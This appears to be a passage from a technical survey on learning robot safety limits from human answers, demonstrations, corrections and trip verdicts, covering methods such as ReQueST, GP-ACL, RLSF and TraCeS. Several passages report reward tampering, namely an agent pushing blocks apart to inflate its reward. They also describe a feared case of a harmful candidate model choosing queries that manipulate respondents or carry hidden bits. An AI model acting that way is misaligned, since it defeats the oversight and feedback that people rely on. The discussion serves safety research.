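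At two minutes per question, Boundary Lookahead would save a user about 18 hours compared with random questions, but it would still take nearly 14 hours. Most of that time goes into close pairs. On a test without the closest pairs, Boundary Lookahead reached the same accuracy after about 50 questions. Mutual information was less dependable, doing worse than random questions on the easiest pairs and also with the largest number of outcomes.

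Chosen questions may have done better for Park and Collins than in the simulations by Keswani and colleagues because the two studies made their respondents unreliable in different ways. Park and Collins's users had fixed preferences, even in tests where their bodies adapted to the robot. Their answers varied as they would under response noise, the condition in which BALD also did well for Keswani and colleagues. On a scale where the best outcome scores 1 and the worst 0, noise reversed a user's choice 24% of the time when the two outcomes' scores differed by 0.02, but only 0.23% of the time when they differed by 0.08.

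The learners also differed. Park and Collins used a flexible model that could represent curved preferences and allowed up to 1,000 questions, while Keswani and colleagues' learners had at most 50 in which to recover from a change. When Park and Collins replaced their model with a weighted sum, the error stopped falling before it reached 10%. Leaving out outcomes that users cared about also did a lot of harm, as missing features had for Keswani and colleagues.

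Castro and Nowak's theory, which also seems to conflict with Park and Collins's result, addresses a different case. It shows that noise near the boundary removes the exponential advantage of chosen questions, but that advantage applies to simple problems such as finding one distance with perfect answers. Park and Collins's learner never had it, because it was estimating a curved function of eight outcomes. They also measured how many questions it took to reach a fixed error of 10%, while the theory describes what happens as the allowed error keeps shrinking.

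Choosing questions should therefore help when a respondent has a settled standard, hesitates mainly over close calls, and decides for reasons the learner can represent. The kidney study found that people often hesitated over close calls, but it did not establish how settled their standards are.

### Whose boundary

Combining several people's answers can correct for individual slips, but those people may also have different limits. In the kidney study, models of two different people agreed on 73% of pairs, not much less than the 80% for two sessions with the same person. For one divisive pair, 53% of choices favoured one patient. Boerstler and colleagues doubt that this shows a real majority, because people went against their own usual choice about 14% of the time.

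Suppose the people in an office have limits spread evenly between 50 and 90 cm, and the robot asks whoever is nearest whether a given distance is enough. The chance of a yes rises linearly from 0% at 50 cm to 100% at 90 cm. The robot would get the same pattern of answers from one person with a limit of 70 cm who becomes less certain near it. More answers will make the estimate of 70 cm more precise, but half the people in the office want more room than that. Taking the majority of three colleagues' answers also gives an estimate of 70 cm.

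The robot could instead permit only what everyone accepts, but then one mistaken no would rule out an acceptable pass. If 20 people each answer wrongly 10% of the time, a pass acceptable to all of them gets 20 yeses only 12% of the time. To separate errors from real disagreement, the robot has to ask the same person more than once. If someone's answers vary when the question is repeated, they are unsure. If two people each give steady but different answers, they have different limits.

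A robot that recognises people can learn a separate limit for each of them, which takes at least eight questions per person. Otherwise somebody has to decide whether the robot should follow the strictest person, the majority or a rule that the office has agreed on. No method of choosing questions can settle that, because every answer may accurately report what one person wants.

### Demonstrators make mistakes too

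Watching people avoids awkward questions about 59.4 and 60.2 cm, but people also misjudge gaps, get distracted and squeeze past one another when they are late. A robot that takes the closest observed pass as its limit will adopt the worst of these mistakes.

The risk of including a mistake grows with more data. Suppose 1% of passes are closer than the person making them would consider acceptable. The 139 passes that should bring the expected gap below 1 cm then have a 75% chance of including at least one such mistake, and 418 passes have a 98.5% chance. The robot could ignore the closest 1% of passes, but choosing that cutoff requires an estimate of how common mistakes are. If everyone had been careful, the robot would be discarding the close passes that are most informative about the limit.

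Scobee and Sastry's noisy model does not solve this problem, because it assumes that nobody breaks the limit. The learner would need a model in which people occasionally break it, so that a single close pass is weaker evidence that the distance is safe.

Asking people and watching them can also lead to the same error. Someone who underestimates how much room a heavy robot needs to stop may approve a pass that is too close and may walk too close to the robot themselves. If people's answers match their behavior, that is good evidence of the limit they have in mind, but that limit may be unsafe.

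## Asking about dangerous cases without causing harm

When *t* is 60 cm, three of the office robot's eight questions are about unsafe distances (50, 56.3 and 59.4 cm). If it acts out each pass before asking about it, as Simon did when it poured cereal, it comes too close to someone three times. A fast or heavy robot could injure the person it is asking.

The robot can avoid this by describing the pass, drawing it or showing an animation. SABRE also avoids it, by querying an action in an observed state without taking the action. But the question itself can do harm by upsetting respondents, changing their views, or spreading details that somebody could misuse. People may also judge an imagined pass differently from a real one.

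### Composing imagined cases

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) presents reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization (ReQueST), a method for asking about behaviour that has never happened. The learner first uses recorded experience to build a model of its environment, which predicts where it is likely to start and what each action will lead to. It then composes an imagined trajectory, a sequence of states and actions, and shows it to the user, who labels each step good, unsafe or neutral.

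Several neural networks learn to predict these labels, and the learner converts their average prediction into a reward. In one test, a good step earned 1 point, a neutral step 0 and an unsafe step −10. A step with a 10% chance of being unsafe and a 90% chance of being neutral therefore had an expected reward of −1, enough to cancel out one good step. Because ReQueST learns penalties, an agent can still trade safety against other rewards. In a car-racing test, Reddy and colleagues set the penalty for leaving the road at only 1 point and the reward for reaching a new stretch of road at 10, to keep the car from being too cautious.

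ReQueST uses four criteria to compose its questions:

| What the learner maximises | Purpose | Example from the car-racing test |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among the networks | To find labels likely to change the predictions | The car drives to the edge of the road and slows down |
| Predicted reward | To catch bad behaviour that the networks rate highly | The car follows the road and makes a turn |
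| Predicted penalty | To collect unsafe examples, which are otherwise rare | The car leaves the road as fast as it can |
| Difference from earlier cases | To cover behaviour the user has not yet judged | The car stands still |

The disagreement criterion tends to produce boundary cases, while the predicted-reward criterion lets the user correct a mistake before the agent acts on it. In a navigation test, the networks' training data included good states above and to the right of the starting point, and the networks at first predicted that states further in that direction would be even better. The learner queried the user about the far corner, and the user's answer corrected the prediction.

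The value of each criterion depended on the task. In the navigation test, disagreement was the only one of the four criteria whose removal hurt performance. In car racing, removing the search for penalties hurt performance most, because the car rarely reached unsafe states without that search.

### A trap the learner never entered

In the navigation test, an agent on a square map had to reach a goal region and avoid a trap. It trained from the lower left corner, near the goal, but was tested from the upper right corner, near the trap. Reddy and colleagues compared ReQueST with learners that could ask only about states they had visited, either by moving at random or by pursuing the highest predicted reward. These learners rarely went near the trap during training and did not learn to recognise any unsafe states. Their agents failed 75% of the time when deployed. ReQueST classified every unsafe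 state correctly without visiting any while asking questions, and its agent never entered the trap.

Reddy and colleagues designed the test to favour questions about imagined cases. They programmed the model of movement by hand, and each question showed a single jump from the starting point to a chosen point, so the learner could check whether any spot on the map was safe. The perfect score therefore shows the value of choosing cases freely, but gives no evidence that a learned model can depict danger accurately. When the agent's final test started from the same corner as its training, ReQueST did no better than the learners that used questions about real states, and sometimes did worse.

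The users were also simulated. A program labelled every step by a fixed rule, so nobody misread a picture or hesitated over a borderline case.

Building the environment model can be dangerous too. Reddy and colleagues collected its training data by taking random actions, which may lead a real machine into unsafe states. They argue that a designer would need to collect this data only once, since the same model can serve many later tasks, and could use safe demonstrations or records of past failures instead of random actions.

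### Strange questions and familiar ones

An imagined case can be very informative and make no sense. ReQueST therefore looks for the trajectory *τ* that maximises

*J*(*τ*) + *λ* log *p*(*τ*).

Here *J* is the score on one of the four criteria, *p* is the probability the environment model gives the trajectory, and *λ* sets the weight of realism. Suppose the office robot can ask about one of two imagined scenes. An ordinary pass in a corridor has a *J* of 0.3 and a log probability of −2. Passing someone who is standing halfway through a wall has a *J* of 0.9 and a log probability of −10. With *λ* at 0, the robot asks about the person in the wall. With *λ* at 0.1, the ordinary pass scores 0.1 and the strange one −0.1, so the robot asks about the ordinary one.

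The best value of *λ*, which sets how realistic the questions are, differed from task to task. In the navigation test, only *λ* = 0 worked, because the agent could move at most 0.01 of the map's width in one step, so a realistic one-step question could never have reached the trap. In car racing, the most realistic setting was best. With less realism, the learner composed trajectories that Reddy and colleagues found incomprehensible. Even a high *λ* did not fix this until they made each trajectory start from a real recorded state. An intermediate value was best for recognising handwritten digits, where Lang and Baum's learner had failed because it asked people about blurs.

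Unrealistic cases can also change people's answers even when people understand them. *Deontology and Utilitarianism in Real Life* cites evidence that people are less willing to break a moral rule when a dilemma's options and consequences are implausible. Nobody can say which answers are more accurate, because the dilemmas have no agreed solution. In *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, Gold, Pulford and Colman (2014) studied a dilemma in which people's moral judgements depend on the role of the person who acts. When they moved it to a more familiar setting, the effect of the role reversed. A learner that asks about outlandish cases might therefore learn a limit that respondents would reject in ordinary cases.

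### Trying it with people

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022), Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, tested ReQueST with human labellers in a more complicated setting. Their agent saw a three-dimensional arena through a first-person camera and had to collect three apples, one of them behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. In one version, the arena had no walls and the agent could fall off the edge.

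Twenty contractors each explored the arena for eight hours, with instructions to cover it thoroughly and avoid the unsafe parts. Their 15,000 recordings trained the environment model. Contractors then watched short clips generated by the model and drew a curve for each, which rose as the agent approached an apple and fell below zero near the edge. They drew 700 curves in ten hours. The method is meant to learn by asking people, but watching them took 160 of the 170 hours of human work.

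Even in the best case, an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent that learned from its own falls went over the edge more than 900 times before it learned to avoid it. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe acts, all of them mistakes contractors made while exploring. The ReQueST agent collected two of the three apples on average, while the ordinary agent collected all three. Raising the ordinary agent's penalty for falling from 1 point to 5 or 10 did not help, because its training then failed to settle on a solution.

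In another version, the arena contained two blocks that the agent was not supposed to touch, because the distance between them determined its reward. The ordinary agent pushed them apart to give itself a permanently high reward and hardly collected any apples. Only ReQueST's agent could do the task, although it touched the blocks fairly often in the smaller arenas, where they were hard to avoid.

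Rahtz and colleagues also repeated the training without any recordings that contained unsafe states. They collected new curves for clips from the new model, and the agent's safety did not change significantly. The learner did not need recordings of falls, because people could mark the approach to the edge as bad.

The form of the answer made a large difference. When the learner received only the labels good, unsafe and neutral, its agent barely collected one apple. Only about ten of the first 500 clips showed an apple being eaten, so the learner had very few good examples. The curves gave it information about every moment on the way to an apple.

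Imagined clips can also mislead the respondent. If the blocks were out of view in the first frame, the environment model put them in arbitrary places. A contractor could correctly mark such a clip as unsafe when the real spot was clear, or approve a path that a real block obstructed. The models also lost coherence over a full episode and did not match the arena closely enough for Rahtz and colleagues to check the finished agent in simulation, so they had to deploy it to find out how safe it was.

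Rahtz and colleagues' method assumes that people can recognise danger when they see it. The researchers consider this reasonable for current tasks but warn that future AI systems may find ways of tampering that people cannot recognise. A person shown a clip of such tampering would think it harmless and approve it.

### Whether imagined answers predict conduct

People may respond differently to a depiction of danger than to the real situation, even if the depiction is perfectly clear. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, tested this with a version of the trolley problem, in which a person can save several others from harm by diverting it to one. They brought 192 students, one at a time, into a room with an electric-shock machine and two cages. In 20 seconds, the machine would give five mice a painful but non-lethal shock, unless the student pressed a button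 to shock a single mouse instead. No mouse received a shock, but the students did not know that. Another 83 students read a description of the scene and said whether they would press the button.

Of those who imagined the scene, 34% would have left the five mice to be shocked, but only 16% of those who faced it did so. The students had also rated ten imaginary dilemmas about human lives. Their ratings predicted what they would do about imaginary mice (an odds ratio of 2.14, where 1 means no link), but the link with what they did in the room was weaker (1.35) and could have been due to chance.

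The second finding drew several objections, which Bostyn and Roets (2019) discuss in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?* Evans and Brandt pointed out that one significant link and one non-significant link do not show that the two differ. When they tested the difference directly, it was not significant. Bostyn and Roets accept this but add that the study was far too small for that test to settle the question either way. Plunkett and Greene combined two of the ratings into a single score and found a borderline link with real behaviour. Bostyn and Roets reply that the score discards information and rests on assumptions that the data contradict.

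Timing may also explain part of the difference. The students who imagined the mice did so immediately after rating the other dilemmas, whereas the rest came to the laboratory one or two weeks later. People's answers to hard moral questions vary from day to day, so the link between the ratings and the decision about the mice could have been weaker in the laboratory group even if both groups had only imagined the mice.

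Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang (2019) object to the broader conclusion that imaginary dilemmas teach psychologists little. They argue that few people face such a choice but many judge those who do, and that imaginary dilemmas can show how people make those judgments. This matters for safety limits because respondents usually judge what a machine should do and will never have to act themselves.

Later studies found some link between people's answers and their behaviour. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* reports two experiments by Bostyn and colleagues with 794 participants, who could let two people receive a painful shock or redirect it to a third. This time the shocks were real. Answers to imaginary dilemmas predicted behaviour "moderately", though in a later essay, *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest". In *Consequential Ethical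 Dilemmas*, Dickinson (2026) had 301 people decide which of several strangers would lose a $1 bonus. Their choices in imaginary trolley problems four to five years earlier helped predict their decisions. Losing a dollar is a very mild harm, so this result does not show that answers about serious danger would be as dependable.

Participants in the shock experiments faced the same choice twice, and about a third chose differently the second time, mostly to spread the pain fairly. A learner that treated the two choices as identical would record a contradiction, because its description of the case left out who had already been hurt. Imagined cases are especially likely to leave out such history, because the learner composes each one from scratch.

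Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, offer a simpler explanation for the gap between 34% and 16%. People may use the same decision process in both settings but need less persuasion to press the button in one of them. If the same is true of safety limits, asking about imagined cases would shift the boundary by a roughly constant amount. The office robot could check for this shift without endangering anyone by comparing imagined and real passes at generous distances. If people who approved 100 cm on a screen step back when the robot passes at that distance, the robot should add a margin to the other answers.

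It also matters whether the designer wants the robot to follow what people say or what they do. If someone agrees to let a robot come close but then steps back, stepping back is better evidence of how they feel than the earlier yes. For a moral limit, what someone does with 20 seconds to decide may be a worse guide than what they say after reflection.

### Distress and tedium

The mouse experiment also shows how unpleasant a realistic question can be. Students rated their discomfort at 5.34 out of 7 on average, 59 of them gave the highest rating, and one withdrew on seeing the equipment. They found it upsetting even though they were, on average, about 55% sure that no shocks would follow. Those who only read about the mice did not rate their discomfort, so the study cannot show how much a written description would have reduced it.

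Students with more empathy for animals felt worse (a correlation of 0.28), but their empathy did not predict what they did. The most distressed people in this study therefore did not give systematically different answers. If that holds elsewhere, a designer could let people skip upsetting cases without badly distorting the learned limit, but a single experiment with students and mice is weak evidence for such a policy.

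ReQueST's search for predicted penalties is designed to generate the worst behaviour it can. In a racing game, this means driving onto the grass. With a realistic model of a kitchen or a hospital, it could mean repeated scenes of serious injury. The contractors' curves suggest a milder alternative of showing the approach to the danger and stopping before the harm.

Staging a danger can also make later answers less reliable. In *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, Colman, Gold and Pulford criticize the mouse experiment partly for deceiving its participants. Bostyn and Roets defend the deception but acknowledge that it might make people more distrustful in future research. Someone who learns that a robot's near miss was staged may take the next one less seriously.

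Giving feedback on harmless cases can also be a burden. Rahtz and colleagues describe their contractors' work as extremely monotonous, and the contractors reported mild motion sickness during one round of feedback because the display lagged. The researchers recommend good pay, as many breaks as people need, and sharing the work among more people so that nobody does it for too long.

### When the question changes the answer

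Asking people about something can change what they later do, which psychologists call the question–behaviour effect. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) combined 116 published tests of asking people whether they intended or expected to do something. On average, asking increased the behaviour by 0.24 standard deviations. If half of people would have done it without being asked, this would raise the share to about 60%. The effect was larger for desirable behaviour and smaller for risky behaviour.

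More rigorous trials found that asking people about a behaviour changes it much less. Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues (2020), in *Asking questions changes health-related behavior*, pooled 43 randomised trials with about 104,000 participants and found an effect of 0.06, enough to raise the share of people doing something from 50% to between 52 and 53%. They also found signs that studies with positive results were more likely to be published. The six trials whose researchers had registered their plans in advance showed no evidence of any effect (−0.02). A learner that asks plain questions about ordinary behaviour will therefore probably do little to change it.

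Hypothetical questions that introduce new information may be more harmful. During the 2000 US Republican primaries, callers posing as pollsters asked South Carolina voters whether they would support John McCain if they learned of a scandal in his private life. Stanford GSB's *Hypothetically Speaking, Beware* uses this example to explain how a hypothetical can plant a rumour without asserting it. Fitzsimons and Shiv (2001), in *Nonconscious and Contaminative Effects of Hypothetical Questions on Subsequent Decision Making*, found in several experiments that people could not keep such questions from biasing their later choices. Interviews suggested they were unaware of the influence. Thinking harder about the question made the bias stronger, mainly when the information was relevant to the choice.

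This is awkward for a learner, which needs people to think carefully about relevant cases. Suppose the office robot asks, "If I had bumped into someone last week, would 70 cm still be acceptable?" The respondent may get the impression that it did bump into someone, and demand more room from then on. The robot's question would then have caused the preference instability that makes the respondent's earlier answers out of date.

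Moore, Neal and colleagues (2012), in *Wolves in sheep's clothing*, traced the effect to memory. A hypothetical question makes the good or bad facts it mentions easier to recall, which influences votes, legal decisions and purchases. The influence depended on people's awareness of it and on the passage of time, both of which are known to weaken this kind of memory effect. A designer could therefore tell respondents that a case is invented, warn them that it may affect their judgement, and wait before asking about related cases. None of these experiments involved a machine's safety limit, so it is unknown how well the precautions would work there.

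### Hazardous detail

A learner may have to describe a dangerous procedure to ask whether it is acceptable. If the office robot asks, "May I let a visitor into the server room by this route?", the respondent learns the route. Someone who read a log of the robot's questions would learn even more, because a search for the worst possible behaviour produces a list of the worst things the robot could do.

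The evidence for this risk is mostly indirect. The pollsters' question shows that a hypothetical question can spread a claim to people who had never heard it, and the experiments by Moore and colleagues show that such questions make their content easier to recall. Neither measures how often respondents misuse what a question reveals.

A learner can leave out details by asking a feature question, such as whether visitors may enter the server room at all. This works well when the whole category is forbidden. But near a boundary, the verdict may depend on the omitted details, and a respondent who cannot see them has to guess. The designer can then ask the full question of someone who already knows the details, or treat the case as forbidden and accept the lost usefulness. Deleting the log after training would further limit the spread of the details, but it would also prevent anyone from checking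 the answers.

### Questions that nobody should be asked

Some alignment researchers worry about a more extreme possibility, in which a harmful candidate program influences which question the learner asks. Suppose a learner has several candidate programs that predict a person's answers. One is good, but the others may be harmful in ways nobody has noticed. The learner follows the usual rule and asks the person about a case on which the programs disagree.

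A harmful program could match the good one on every ordinary question and differ only on one very strange question. To tell them apart, the learner would ask the person that question. If the question manipulates or misleads the person, discarding the harmful program afterwards is too late to prevent the harm. The question may also corrupt the person's answer and lead the learner to discard the good program instead.

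This cannot happen to the office robot because its candidates are distances. The problem requires candidates complex enough to encode a harmful question, and no experiment described here has produced one. The argument matters more as learners start using large, opaque models as candidates.

One remedy is to ask only about cases that arise during the work, as in Cohn and colleagues' selective sampling. A harmful program could still disagree when a certain case came up, but could not invent the case. Questions about cases that would have come up anyway are unlikely to be harmful to read.

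A harmful program that can only pick one of 1,024 recorded scenes can convey at most 10 bits with its choice, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If it could determine a whole image from the arena experiment, it would control about 166,000 bits, which leaves far more room for a harmful message. This figure assumes the usual 8 bits for each colour value, with three values per pixel and 96 × 72 pixels per image.

ReQueST is exposed to this problem because it searches a huge space of possible scenes and uses the internals of its prediction networks to guide the search. Raising *λ* keeps the scenes closer to ordinary experience, which should help, but a realistic scene can still harm the person who sees it.

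Waiting for real cases is a serious risk because the programs may first disagree when the machine has no time to stop and ask. A learner could look ahead for disagreements among the cases it expects to meet soon, as long as it considers only a modest number and does not inspect the programs' internal workings. But it would then miss the rare dangers that questions about imagined cases are meant to uncover. A designer has to weigh possible harm to the respondent against a possible accident later, and the risk of an accident is currently much better documented.

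### Waiting for accidents

Watching people avoids all the risks of asking, but a robot that only watches sees unsafe examples only by chance. Suppose one office pass in 10,000 injures someone. The robot would have to watch about 30,000 passes for a 95% chance of seeing one injury, and someone would have to be hurt to provide that example. If the injury happened at 40 cm, it still wouldn't show whether 55 cm was safe.

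A learner can learn from harm it did not cause. Rahtz and colleagues note that recordings of people doing work they would have done anyway add no violations, and using an incident archive causes no new injuries. But a robot that could warn someone and stays silent to see what happens shares responsibility for the result. Delay is also a problem, because until the robot has learned the limit, it must either work without it or stand idle.

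Asking people to explore for the learner's benefit can endanger them. Every fall during ReQueST's training in the arena happened while contractors were supplying recordings, not because of a question. On a real roof or factory floor, those falls would have injured people. Rahtz and colleagues had not tried very hard to prevent the falls and suggest paying contractors to be more careful.

Near misses are a safer source of evidence because they show where the danger is without anyone getting hurt. They were enough in the arena, where the edge was visible from a distance, but some dangers come without warning. If a robot holds a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, the cup is safe until the grip opens. Rahtz and colleagues suggest letting the learner watch plastic cups fall instead, in the hope that what it learns will carry over to porcelain.

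## Requested demonstrations, corrections and comparisons

A robot that only watches people may wait a long time to see a near miss, so it can instead give someone a task that should bring them to the safety limit. A person can also steer the robot while it moves, judge a whole trip at once, or say which of two trips was better. These responses carry more information than a yes or no about a single moment, or take less effort to get, but they are harder to interpret.

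### Requesting a demonstration at the boundary

*Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* presents GP-ACL, an algorithm that requests demonstrations where its estimate of the boundary is most uncertain. Like the methods that infer limits from unrequested demonstrations, GP-ACL assumes that the demonstrator minimises a known cost. Here the cost is the sum of the squared distances between successive points, which favours short, smooth paths.

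GP-ACL first looks for places where a demonstration touches the boundary. At each point on the path, it checks whether the known cost and the known limits alone could explain the movement. If they can't, the unknown constraint must be restricting the path there, so the point lies on the boundary. The calculation also shows which way the boundary faces at that point. For example, if someone walks round a table as closely as the limit allows, their path touches the boundary along the curve, but not on the straight stretches before and after.

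GP-ACL then estimates the constraint by fitting a Gaussian process to these boundary points. This statistical model gives an estimate and a degree of uncertainty for every point, with uncertainty growing with distance from the boundary points. GP-ACL draws several plausible constraints from the model and finds the point on each one's boundary where the model is most uncertain.

Finally, the algorithm picks a start and a goal that should make the demonstrator press against that point. If the unsafe region bulges outwards there, it places the start and goal on either side of the bulge, so that the straight line between them would cut through the region. If the region curves inwards, it places them on a line that crosses the boundary at a right angle. The shape isn't known in advance, so the algorithm requests both kinds of demonstration.

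The researchers compared GP-ACL with a learner that requested demonstrations between random starts and goals. They measured the share of randomly chosen points that each learner classified correctly.

| Simulated machine and unsafe region | GP-ACL | Random starts and goals |
|---|---|---|
| Unicycle, first region | 0.9996 | 0.9788 |
| Unicycle, second region | 1.0 | 0.9912 |
| Unicycle, third region | 0.9956 | 0.9492 |
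| Quadcopter, hourglass-shaped region | 0.9919 | 0.9423 |

Each unicycle region had 2,500 test points. In the third region, GP-ACL misclassified 11 of them and the random learner misclassified 127. Both learners classified most of the interior correctly, and the largest gains were near the boundary. A robot that takes the shortest permitted route spends much of its time near the boundary, so the gains are more important than they look as percentages. The gains were smaller for a simpler vehicle avoiding a rectangle (0.9762 against 0.9692).

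An optimiser, not a person, generated these demonstrations by minimising exactly the cost the learner assumed, so they went right up to the boundary whenever that saved effort. If a person left an extra 20 cm around the table, GP-ACL would put the boundary 20 cm too far out.

The requests can also be risky. GP-ACL never requires an unsafe demonstration, but the minimum estimated probability of being safe was only 55% for most of its start and goal points, and only 30% for some. A person would have to notice an unsafe starting point and refuse it. The refusal would be good evidence about the limit, but the algorithm has no step that uses it.

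### Corrections during the movement

A correction takes less planning, because the person only reacts to what the robot is doing. In *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback*, the person gives a direction, such as "left" or "up", and the robot ignores how hard they push. The robot uses model predictive control (MPC), which means that it plans a short way ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. Each plan minimises

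*J* − *γ* ln(−*g*).

*J* is the cost of the task, and *g* is the constraint function, which is negative for safe plans. As a plan gets closer to the limit, −*g* approaches zero and the second term grows without bound. The number *γ* sets this term's weight.

Suppose every extra centimetre of distance adds one point to the office robot's total, because it lengthens the route, and *γ* is 20. The total for a pass at distance *d* is then *d* − 20 ln(*d* − *t*), which is lowest when the robot passes 20 cm outside the limit. If the robot estimates *t* at 50 cm, it plans to pass at 70 cm, and a colleague motions it away.

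The method assumes that corrections, on average, point in a direction that would lower this total if the robot knew the person's true limit. Moving away from 70 cm lowers the total only if *t* is more than 50 cm. The method also assumes that people correct the robot before it crosses their limit, so *t* must be less than 70 cm. One correction therefore narrows *t* to between 50 and 70 cm, whereas a yes to a question about 70 cm would show only that *t* is at most 70 cm.

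For more complicated limits, *g* is a weighted sum of features whose weights the robot has to learn. Each correction makes two straight cuts through the set of possible weights, one of which passes through the robot's current estimate. The robot keeps that estimate at the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits in the remaining set, so with *r* weights, every correction removes at least a fraction 1/*r* of the set's volume. With ten weights, seven corrections remove at least half of it.

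In a simulation with two weights, the method needed about 12 corrections on average, compared with about 240 for a method that treated both the size and direction of each correction as accurate. The first method detects a wrong set of candidates by checking whether its estimates drift towards the edge of the range the designer allowed.

Fifteen people then tried the method on two simulated tasks and a real robot arm:

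| Task | Successful trials | Average corrections in a successful trial |
|---|---|---|
| Flying a drone through a gate | 89.3% | 15.7 |
| Moving a robot arm through a slot | 89.3% | 16.5 |
| Pouring water with a real arm | 84.0% | 6.9 |

A pouring trial counted as successful if more than 50 grams of water reached the target, so the success rate doesn't measure how much the robot spilled.

Wrong corrections were the main cause of failure. Like a false answer to a yes-or-no question, a wrong correction can permanently remove the true constraint from the candidates. For example, someone who wants the robot to stay 90 cm away might not motion it away until it is at 70 cm, and the robot would infer that their limit is below 70 cm. People in the study were supposed to press an emergency stop when the robot was already too close, but the robot restarts after a stop without learning from it.

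The drone also learned a boundary that matched the top edge of the gate but left out the bottom one. All its targets were higher than the gate, so it kept approaching the top edge, and people corrected it there. The researchers expect the drone to fail if it gets a target below the gate. They suggest more varied targets, which GP-ACL's way of choosing starts and goals could supply.

### One verdict for a whole trip

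Correcting a robot requires someone to watch it continuously and react in time. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) presents Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF), which instead collects an evaluator's judgments between rounds of training. The evaluator sees a recorded trip, divided into segments, and labels a segment unsafe if anything unsafe happens in it.

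The label doesn't show which moment was at fault. In principle, the probability that a segment is safe is the product of the probabilities that its steps are safe, but over a long segment this product shrinks towards zero and training becomes unstable. RLSF therefore gives every step the label of its whole segment and trains an ordinary classifier on the steps. With enough data, the estimated probability that a step *s* is safe approaches

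*p*(*s*) = *d*_g(*s*) / (*d*_g(*s*) + *d*_b(*s*)),

where *d*_g and *d*_b are how often the step occurs in safe and unsafe segments. RLSF marks a step unsafe if this value is below one half.

Suppose the office robot goes down a corridor on ten recorded trips, and on seven of them it continues to the kitchen and crowds somebody there. RLSF marks the corridor unsafe because it appears in seven unsafe trips and three safe ones, although nothing went wrong in the corridor itself. Ten more safe trips through the corridor would correct the mistake.

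If the evaluator is always right and the data cover every step, the learned limit never allows an unsafe step, because an unsafe step never appears in a segment labelled safe. Chirra and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, an agent that respects the learned limit also respects the true one. The agent may still be unnecessarily cautious. Only single-step segments are certain to prevent this, and an evaluator who labels single steps is again answering membership queries.

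Chirra and colleagues had to label single steps in their hardest tests. In two navigation tasks, the robot touched small obstacles so briefly that the learner needed more precise feedback. In a driving simulator, the untrained car drove so dangerously that every long segment would have been unsafe, leaving the learner no safe ones for comparison. In the remaining tasks, one label covered a whole episode.

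Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, show how much the caution can lower an agent's return. They trained RLSF with labels for segments of a navigation task, and it earned a return of 5.8, compared with 23.5 for an agent that knew the true costs. In the original study, RLSF had a label for every step of a similar task and earned 24.7, compared with 26.2 for the best agent that knew the costs. The two studies also used different safety thresholds, so the length of the segments may not explain the whole difference.

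To reduce the number of labels, RLSF shows the evaluator only trips that contain enough states the evaluator has never seen. Queries become rarer as the agent runs out of new places to go. With about 2,000 queries for each method, choosing trips this way worked better than choosing them at random or by the classifier's uncertainty. But it can leave the corridor wrongly marked, since later trips through familiar places may not prompt a query.

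*TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025) tries to identify when a violation happened. An evaluator says whether a trip has stayed acceptable up to a certain point, and the method assumes that nothing later can undo a violation. If a trip is acceptable up to step 20 but not up to step 40, the violation happened in steps 21 to 40. To estimate the probability that a trip is still acceptable, the learner multiplies factors between 0 and 1, one for each step.

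Suppose the factors for corridor, doorway, kitchen and desk are 1, 1, 0.1 and 1. The probability falls from 100% to 10% in the kitchen, so the kitchen accounts for the rejection. The corridor can keep a factor near 1 even in a rejected trip, because it also appears in accepted ones. Training then uses the negative logarithm of each factor as the cost of that step.

RLSF must be given the total cost the evaluator will tolerate, while TraCeS learns it from the verdicts. TraCeS kept its average cost below the threshold on all eight tasks in the main comparison. It used between about 2,700 and 5,800 labelled trips per task, fewer than RLSF on six of the eight. People took 3.3 seconds to answer each of Simon's label questions. At that rate, 2,700 verdicts would take about two and a half hours, not counting the time to watch the trips.

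Almost all the feedback in both studies came from programs with access to the true costs. The exception was a small test where a person judged whether a simulated running robot fell within 150 steps. There, with 100 labelled trips per training run, TraCeS avoided falls more often than RLSF. A fall is easy to see, though, whereas a person watching a long office trip might miss one pass that was 5 cm too close.

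### Comparisons and rare, severe failures

People may find it easier to say which of two trips was safer than to decide whether either was safe enough. The usual way to learn from such answers is the Bradley–Terry model. If *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the total safety costs of two trips, the probability that a person prefers the first is

P(1 ≻ 2) = exp(*C*₂) / (exp(*C*₁) + exp(*C*₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(*C*₁ − *C*₂)).

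If two trips have costs of 1 and 3, the person picks the first trip 88% of the time, and the same is true for costs of 101 and 103, because only the difference counts. Comparisons alone therefore cannot show how much cost is acceptable. Li and colleagues also collect a safe or unsafe label for each trip, which they treat as a comparison with an imaginary trip exactly at the limit. They set the learned cost of that imaginary trip to 0, so the predicted probability that a person calls a trip of cost *C* unsafe is 1/(1 + exp(−*C*)).

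Li and colleagues found that this model can rank trips correctly and still underestimate how dangerous they are on average. Real safety costs often have a heavy tail, meaning that a few trips are far worse than the rest. A robot that hits one obstacle is more likely to get into further trouble, so its costs accumulate. The costs the model learns tend to be spread more symmetrically.

The formula helps to explain why. When one trip scores 5 points worse than another, the model already predicts that people will prefer the better one 99.3% of the time. Raising the difference to 50 points hardly changes the prediction, so it is hard to tell from people's answers how bad the worst trips are.

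A cost model can rank trips correctly and still give the wrong result when the constraint is a cap on average cost. Suppose five of a robot's 100 trips cost 60 points each and the rest cost nothing, for an average of 3. A model that assigns 20 points to each of the five bad trips has the right order but an average of 1. If the cap is 2, the robot passes under the model even though it breaks the limit.

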